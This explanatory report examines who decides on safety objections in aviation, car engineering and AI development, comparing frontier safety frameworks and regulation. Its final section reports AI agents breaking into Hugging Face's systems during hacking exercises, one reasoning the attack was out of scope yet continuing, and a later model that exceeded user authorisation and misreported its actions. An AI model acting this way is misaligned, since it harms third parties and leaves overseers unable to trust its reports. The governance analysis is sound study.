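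The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The FAA (2025) later proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one violation, a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the plane didn't comply with the standards.

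The FAA can also take its authority back, which worries a manufacturer more than a fine of this size. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). In 2022 it also renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years instead of the usual five, so that it could require improvements first (Senate Commerce Committee letter, 2025). From late September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA compared the results over eight months, found them similar, and in July 2026 let Boeing certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again (FAA, 2026).

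Having Boeing and FAA inspectors alternate weeks was a sensible test, since the planes came off the same production lines and only the inspectors changed. It's good evidence that Boeing's inspectors find much the same faults as the FAA's when everyone knows their findings will be compared, but it can't show what Boeing's inspectors will do in a few years if a delivery is late and nobody is checking their findings against the FAA's.

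### Cars

Carmakers use a standard that specifies how far a reviewer must be from the people whose work they review. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It has four levels of independence:

| Level | Who carries out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, but the review is recommended rather than required |
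| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct boss |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and release authority |

Release authority is the power to decide that a product may go into production. At I3, the reviewers can't belong to the department that wants its work released, or depend on it for their budget. They recommend accepting the product's safety, accepting it on conditions or rejecting it, but somebody else has release authority. After a rejection, the standard requires the company to correct the problems and repeat the assessment, so a manager can't note the objection and carry on.

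The required independence depends on the danger. A team rates each hazard for severity (S, up to 3), for how often the driving situation occurs (E, up to 4), and for how hard it would be for the driver to control the car (C, up to 3). The standard sets out the results in a table, but if none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same answer:

S + E + C = 10 → level D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A; below 7 → ordinary quality management

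Suppose the steering could suddenly lock at motorway speed, and the team gives this fault the highest rating on all three scales. The total is 10, or level D, so the final safety assessment requires I3. If the team decides that most drivers could cope and lowers C to 2, the total falls to 9, and I2 is enough. A team could therefore get a less independent reviewer by being optimistic about how well drivers would cope, as GM's engineers were about the stalling Cobalt. To guard against this, the standard requires I3 for the review of the ratings themselves, whatever level they produce.

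No law in the United States requires the standard, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles, so its effect depends on whether a company is willing to use it.

Uber's self-driving unit had little of this structure in March 2018, when one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. The software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In simulations by Volvo,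 that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A company with a safety manager might have made the same choice, but someone would have been responsible for asking what the second operator contributed to safety.

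Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and that operators lacked proper training, The Information reported in December 2018. He had no power to stop the tests, which Uber suspended only after Herzberg died. The company later put a second person back in the car, appointed people to be responsible for safety and began to build a formal safety management system. The NTSB welcomed these changes.

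### Safety staff who can't give orders

Miller's position is common. RMIT's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry* describes safety professionals in construction firms as typically having little authority, so they have to influence the people who do. For Safeguard's *Tactics to influence*, 30 experienced safety professionals in Australia and New Zealand described 35 successful attempts to persuade managers and 32 that met resistance. They did best with a business case or solid evidence, and worse with a brief explanation or a bare assertion. *How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations?* (Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2021) found that safety professionals usually started with rational arguments. If these failed, they looked for allies or appealed to rules and higher authority.

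Thiokol's engineers argued rationally from incomplete data and had no time for a second attempt. Persuasion may be enough for a safety adviser who works with the same site manager for years and can come back next week with better numbers, but someone who can't give orders gets only one chance to persuade on the eve of a launch.

*Gatekeepers Under Pressure*, by Ayres, May and colleagues, surveyed 335 people working in engineering in January and February 2026 about the pressure they face. Of the 19 health and safety professionals, 12 (63%) said they often met resistance when they raised a concern, compared with 28% of quality engineers. In the same group, 58% said that people often rushed risk assessments or did them superficially, and 32% often felt pressure to accept more risk than they thought right. Because the group was so small, the true figure behind the 63% could be anywhere from about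 41% to 81%, even if the 19 were a random sample.

Only two of the 19 said they were often pressured to sign off before the safety requirements were met, and only two said senior people often bypassed the safety process. If that is typical, safety staff face daily friction but are seldom overruled. Ayres and colleagues suggest that status partly explains the friction. Most of the health and safety professionals had no degree, whereas 90% of the quality engineers and 75% of all respondents did. The survey can't separate this from the simpler explanation that telling people to stop work annoys them more than telling them to correct a document. Status also wouldn't explain Thiokol, where the objectors were expert engineers and were still overruled.

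Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey observed safety officers in a university's laboratories for *Governing the Gap* (2011). The university had committed itself to a new safety system after a dispute with environmental regulators. The officers could cite the rules, but the scientists ran their own labs and brought in the grants, so few took orders from an inspector. The officers who got results spent time in the labs, learned how people actually worked, and negotiated arrangements that met the purpose of a rule without making the experiments impossible. Huising and Silbey call this relational regulation. They thought the gap between rules and practice would never close and that somebody had to keep managing it.

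In a later study, *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising compared two groups of safety specialists at a university. The group that did menial jobs in the labs won the scientists' cooperation, while the group that left such work to others had trouble getting them to comply. The first group knew what was going on in the labs and had done the scientists favours. This suggests a reason for safety staff at a software company to run tests for product teams instead of only reviewing the results, though they might become reluctant to upset people they had befriended. In *Work functions shaping the ability to innovate*, Asplund and Ulfvengren (2019) found that safety engineers were good at identifying workable changes to a firm's structure and procedures, which they attribute to the engineers' understanding of safety culture.

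### What carries over to software and AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers wrongly treat safety as a new problem to solve from scratch. They recommend senior safety roles, rewards for "curmudgeons" who look for flaws, and honest self-examination after near misses. In their view, too much AI safety work tries to improve the model, when accidents come from the whole system around it, including incentives and deadlines. They also reject treating speculative future AI as a disaster in itself.

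The argument about incentives is persuasive, but its evidence comes largely from disasters. Constant rushing and bosses who dislike bad news came before many accidents, but they are also common at companies that never have one. Measuring how much these habits raise the risk would require counting the companies that had them and no accident, as the Rogers Commission did with the undamaged flights.

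The lessons about overrides and about pay and careers transfer most easily because neither is specific to rockets or aeroplanes. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the product team will feel the same pressure whether the product is a 737 or a chatbot. A vice-president at a software company can also record an objection and sign for the risk, as Griffin did.

Other parts of the older systems rely on hazards that people have already identified and measured. NASA's technical authorities decide on waivers to written requirements. An ISO 26262 review starts from a list of malfunctions, and engineers can estimate how often a driver takes a sharp bend. Nobody has comparable figures for a general chatbot, which people use for medical advice, homework and many other purposes. A chatbot can also cause harm without any malfunction in the standard's sense. If the company has no agreed limit on dangerous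 answers, an independent reviewer can only set their opinion against the product manager's.

But the hazards in the older industries were less settled than they look now. NASA's limit for O-ring damage changed after each flight, and Uber's software made no allowance for a woman crossing the road where there was no crosswalk. A chatbot company could adopt two practices that would have helped in both cases, which are to have someone outside the product team check the list of hazards and to set the acceptable limits before the test results come in.

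The lack of a strong regulator is harder to make up for. Boeing's inspectors can refuse to sign because the FAA backs them. In November 2026, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line comes to life*). If an inspector at a software company refuses, perhaps no one outside the company would find out. Uber's unit was closer to the software company's position, since Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with very little oversight.

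Aircraft makers also have much more time. The FAA certified the smallest 737 MAX in August 2026, more than eight years after its first flight, and AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to rules that Congress made after the crashes. A company that updates its chatbot every month can't wait that long for a review. But it can release an update to a few users first and withdraw it quickly. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days, an option NASA didn't have once Challenger had launched. A reviewer can reasonably be less strict about mistakes that the company can undo. But a patient with a blood clot who stays at home on a chatbot's advice may die before the company restores the old version, so the reviewer has to be as strict about such answers as if the update couldn't be withdrawn.

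## What do AI developers' own rules and the law say about who decides?

OpenAI's rules give its chief executive the decision on whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares that decision with one other person. These rules are in the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which specify which dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards and who judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The European Union and several American states now regulate how the largest developers manage these risks. Their laws partly cover responsibility for safety inside a company but don't give safety staff a veto over releases.

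The frameworks cover only extreme risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal obligations, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. One of its benchmarks for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The chatbot that overlooks blood clots fits none of the four categories, even if it contributes to more than 50 deaths over a year. A dispute about it would belong in a company's ordinary launch review, like the doubts about the GPT-4o update.

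### OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. The group judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" capability threshold. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development.

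Staff then write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes. Its members are supposed to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The group therefore has only what Bain calls input. It can't delay a launch by withholding its advice, because the framework lets the company's leaders decide without it and specifies that the group can't "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who objected to several launches might not get a second term.

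The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, such as an update that proves unexpectedly capable. That decision could matter a good deal. GM's ignition switch took years to reach the recall committee, largely because of how engineers had classified the defect.

A chief executive who launches against the group's advice should also expect colleagues to find out. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

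The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. Colleagues, and usually outsiders whom the company trusts, look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release. After approving the report, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees.

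Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each launch, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a single launch, the most important rule is probably a line in the officer's job description, which includes approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Read literally, this would let the officer stop a launch that the chief executive wanted. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can appoint or dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses, the officer has little power to stop a launch.

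It also matters who has the job. In 2024, Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A founder is harder to intimidate than the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA, but a chief science officer also helps build the models.

Anthropic may conclude that the AI industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, but that its own models add little to it because competitors have similar ones. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. If the analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the trust must also both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can delay the decision by doing nothing.

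*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this condition more broadly, as covering any decision partly based on marginal risk. The policy's wording is more open to dispute, and it doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a "major" role. The officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so the people who may need permission could also decide whether they need it.

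Anthropic has a better rule for redactions. If the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge it, Anthropic must treat the report as significantly redacted. It must then get an outside review if the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or one that dramatically accelerates AI progress by automating research. The same rule would work for marginal risk, letting any one of the four insist on a vote by the board and the trust.

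The outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision, so a critical review could embarrass them but probably wouldn't stop them. Anthropic says it will try to complete these reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

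Until February 2026, Anthropic also bound its chief executive with a promise to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. A promise like this takes part of the decision away from everyone in the company until the company rewrites it. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise, which gave the chief executive and the officer more discretion.

Anthropic argues that if the careful developers stop alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That may well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it lacks a strong argument that the model is safe and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one.

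### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers published less about who decides in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework allowed the general release of a model with dangerous capabilities only after a governance body had found the case for its safety adequate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", though Google's progress report identifies the Launch Review forum as the body that approves releases.

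At Meta, a leadership team looks at the remaining risk and can approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta clearly commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model could already enable the same catastrophe, the rule might not apply.

Microsoft gives the decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates, who receive a recommendation and the test results. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest score of any company for making clear who is responsible for managing risks. xAI planned to appoint an owner for each main risk, but didn't make clear in its framework who approves a release. xAI also wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves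 a lot to an unnamed person's judgement.

| Developer | Document | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Staff test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | In-house experts write a Risk Report, and colleagues comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the trust must also approve | Not specified |
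| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Its own teams | An unnamed governance body | Not specified |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers if needed | A leadership team | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Staff test the model and make a recommendation | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified |
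| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

A decision marked "Not specified" may still be reversible, because a board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive, whatever the safety framework contains. But a board with no defined role in releases may hear about a disputed launch only after it has happened. The 2025 versions of the frameworks may be out of date, because California has since required the largest developers to publish frameworks covering specified topics.

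### What the frameworks leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The companies ranged from leading developers to smaller ones such as Cohere and Magic. Each score was a percentage showing how fully a framework covered a criterion.

The median company scored 20% on risk governance, which includes decision-making, oversight, audit and staff's freedom to speak up. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by G42, an Abu Dhabi company, at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

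The companies did best at describing how they decide whether to release a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on this, and six of those scored 75%. They did much worse at making particular people responsible for risks, with nine scoring 25% or less. Only three companies scored above zero for having a committee of managers dedicated to risk: G42 (90%), Meta (25%) and Amazon (10%).

The zeros partly depend on how the researchers defined a committee. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee but zero as a management committee, which seems fair because the group only advises. G42's committee consists of the head of technology risk, the company's top lawyer and two executives in charge of responsible AI. None of them runs a product, so they should be under less pressure than a product manager to launch on time.

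Oddly, companies describe the steps of a decision much better than they describe who answers for the result. This may be because a procedure spreads responsibility over everyone who took part, while naming one person tells the public whom to blame. Companies may also expect to reorganise and not want to rewrite the document each time.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is often unclear "who has final decision or veto rights". This fits xAI and Google DeepMind better than OpenAI, whose framework explicitly states that the chief executive decides. OpenAI's problem is the independence of its advisers, who owe their positions to the leaders they advise. Across the companies, the researchers also found few people whose job was to challenge leaders. Only Anthropic had a clearly described executive risk officer, and it was unclear whether that officer was meant to make decisions or challenge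 them.

Audits wouldn't fill this gap. Seven of the 12 frameworks didn't provide for any internal audit. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received and approved a Risk Report without assessing whether the approval was sensible.

A company can score highly for its written commitments even if its staff don't follow them. Boeing's reforms also looked better on paper than they did to the engineers who still reported to their old bosses. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may make more ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, for example, can more easily promise a strong risk committee if it rarely has a model dangerous enough for the committee to discuss. A company could also be stricter in practice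 than its framework suggests.

### Changes to the frameworks

Some of these frameworks have changed since the researchers scored them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. When it announced the first, Anthropic (2026) said the new measures would make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. Stelling and colleagues, who had scored an earlier version, note that Anthropic explained publicly and at length why it had dropped its promise to pause alone.

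Other companies gave less explanation. xAI revised its framework in August 2025, while the study was under way, changing "would" to "may" in several places and dropping a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind also revised its framework during the study. The researchers generally found it hard to tell from outside whether a company had learned something or just weakened its commitments.

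In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached Critical capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company was concerned because one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and still linked to the April 2025 framework.

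The old framework was clear about who would decide on Astra, but much less clear about what counts as safe enough. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI had described its security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. Without a written standard, the advisory group can offer only its own judgement, which a chief executive can dismiss more easily than a failed test.

Who carries out the assessments is also in some doubt. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. The advisory group relies on other people's tests, so a reorganisation could affect it even if its formal powers stayed the same.

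The power to change the safety rules also gives a form of final say. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's managers therefore need the board's approval to relax a rule. OpenAI's leaders apparently don't, although OpenAI's board could reverse their decision.

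### Powers outside management

The strongest check on OpenAI's chief executive came in October 2025, six months after the Preparedness Framework, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied that the change protected the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI made several commitments to win their agreement.

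Under these commitments, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can order safeguards for a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

OpenAI also agreed that the committee's chair would not sit on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receive information about safety. This arrangement is fairly close to the independent authority that the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA.

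The committee isn't completely separate from the company, however. The foundation's and the company's boards can share most of their members. OpenAI only had to ensure that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, weren't on the company's board. The other committee members may have to halt a launch they support as company directors.

A launch also doesn't need the committee's approval, so the committee's power depends on hearing about a problem in time. Outside directors with other jobs can't study every release, so they may have little real authority. The committee would be more powerful if the advisory group had to tell it directly whenever the chief executive rejected a recommendation.

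Still, the commitments have a clear advantage over a company's own rules, because OpenAI's leaders can't drop a promise to two attorneys general by publishing a new version, as they can with a rule in the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly through the company's board. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees were not supposed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

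The trustees' power to elect directors is considerable, because the board can replace the chief executive, but it works slowly. If the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive disagree about a launch two weeks away, waiting for a board seat to open would take too long. The trustees can call the directors they elected, which might be enough. But Anthropic's policy doesn't give the trustees a formal way to stop a release, except in decisions based largely on marginal risk.

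### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

Under the safety chapter, companies should divide responsibility for extreme risks into four parts:

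| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners to manage the risks and checking how they do it | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
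| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate | Internal auditors, with outside ones where appropriate |

Banks and other regulated businesses have long used a similar division. The people who earn the money are responsible for the risks that come with it, others oversee them, and auditors check both groups. A company that divides the work this way can presume that it meets this part of the code, but it may adapt the division to its own structure.

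If the chatbot company sold a model that the code covers, its head of product could be responsible for the risks and its chief risk officer would monitor them. Under the code, the chief risk officer should have adequate resources, and their success shouldn't depend on the product, but the code doesn't give them a veto over a launch they think is too dangerous. The company may launch the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and it can leave that determination to the chief executive.

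Even so, the code could let a chief risk officer argue with the head of product as an equal, whereas ethics staff often had to ask product managers for a share of their budgets. Under the separation of roles, a chief science officer like Jared Kaplan could own the risks but couldn't be the executive who monitors them.

OpenAI has given oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which is legally the provider of its most powerful models in the EU. The directors have formal authority, but the process they oversee takes place largely in California, so their actual authority will depend on what their American colleagues tell them and how early they tell them.

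The European Commission has a stronger power from outside the company. It can require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that break the rules. A recall would stop further use of the model, but it couldn't undo earlier harm or destroy a weapon design the model had already helped someone produce.

### What American states require

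California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance practices ensure that they follow these processes. But the law doesn't require a risk officer or specify who must make the final decision.

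SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously. Developers must pass these reports on to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A tester's concern could then reach them even if a boss had dismissed it, though a quarterly report might arrive after the product has launched.

The law makes companies' own promises more binding. A developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes that its head of safety must approve every release could break the law by launching without that approval. If it writes instead that its chief executive will consider the safety staff's advice, the chief executive can read the advice, reject it and still comply. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend the weaker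 wording. Waldman described a similar problem in privacy law.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the documents they use to comply with the law separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's framework for California is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic covers its statutory duties in separate compliance frameworks. Each company could argue that breaking its voluntary policy doesn't break the framework it must legally follow. The argument looks weaker for OpenAI, because its legal document refers readers to the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it makes deployment decisions.

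The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. It would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither rule would have given the designated staff a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

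The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might discover that a company released a model without an approval that its own framework required, but because audits are annual, the company may have replaced the model by then.

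## Who decided when AI developers faced safety objections?

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or shelved AI models on safety grounds in 2026. Each time, the public learned who announced the decision but not who argued for or against it. The companies' rules suggest that the chief executives had the final say, and nothing in these cases indicates that safety staff could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

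### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, very hard hacking exercises. Instead of solving them, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, one agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope" but justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and the other agents were doing it.

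By its own account, OpenAI then paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks, including some for its upcoming Astra model, while it secured its systems. The journalist Seetharaman reported that the company had paused much of its model development. Both descriptions may be accurate, but "certain" and "much" are vague, and outsiders can't check which runs stopped. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

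No report identifies anyone at OpenAI who demanded the pause. Another company had already suffered harm, so nobody had to win an argument about a hypothetical risk. Ethics staff told researchers that they gained power during a crisis, and OpenAI's security staff seem to have gained it the same way. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes one of them, Michael Dalton, who told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

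A written rule also played a part. The framework's rule on safeguards during development applies once a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August because the model might have reached that level. When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for a release. An employee who wanted to slow Astra down in August could therefore point to a requirement, which most of the ethics staff in the earlier studies couldn't do. But OpenAI decided for itself when the requirement applied and when it had been met.

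Outsiders can confirm parts of this account. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. The evidence for the safeguards came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past this layer of protection, though OpenAI had others. In a test based on the July exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

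In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that kept most closely to what its developers and users wanted. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, and the institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, so OpenAI's results weren't necessarily wrong. But a chief executive who relied only on OpenAI's tests would have had more reassuring evidence than one who had also seen the institute's.

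### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the report that evening, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The public therefore first heard about the decision from a newspaper, though OpenAI might have announced it anyway, since its annual developer event was the next day.

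Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. The combination is worse than either fault alone. A user can restore files that an agent deleted without permission if the agent reports the deletion, but may not notice an unreported deletion until the backups are gone.

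Jain may have made the decision, recommended it to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or only explained what others had decided. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes it only to "OpenAI", as the company did. It's also unclear which of its procedures OpenAI followed. The Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive, but it covers only extreme risks. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI had separately promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. It may have been keeping that promise when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

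OpenAI had also tightened its rules on internal use. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". A model that fails a blocking test stays off the company's systems without anyone having to stand up to a vice-president, which relieves safety staff of some of the pressure that Thiokol's engineers faced. However, someone has to set the passing score, and it can presumably be changed.

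None of OpenAI's published rules gives the head of safety systems a veto, so it is unclear whether Jain could have stopped the launch against Altman's wishes. Jain may have had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because a chief executive can't run these tests himself and has to rely on the people who do. Overruling them would also have been awkward in September 2026, so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. But the outcome would look the same from outside if Altman had simply read the results and agreed with Jain.

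The decision does seem to have hurt OpenAI. Jackson points out that the company gave up a new model the day before its developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to dismiss the announcement as a way of exciting investors, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The publicity theory isn't very convincing in any case, because an agent that misleads its own users is a poor advertisement.

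Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but couldn't assess it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined the two things it tested, and that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the test scores and the passing marks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed the standard or failed it badly.

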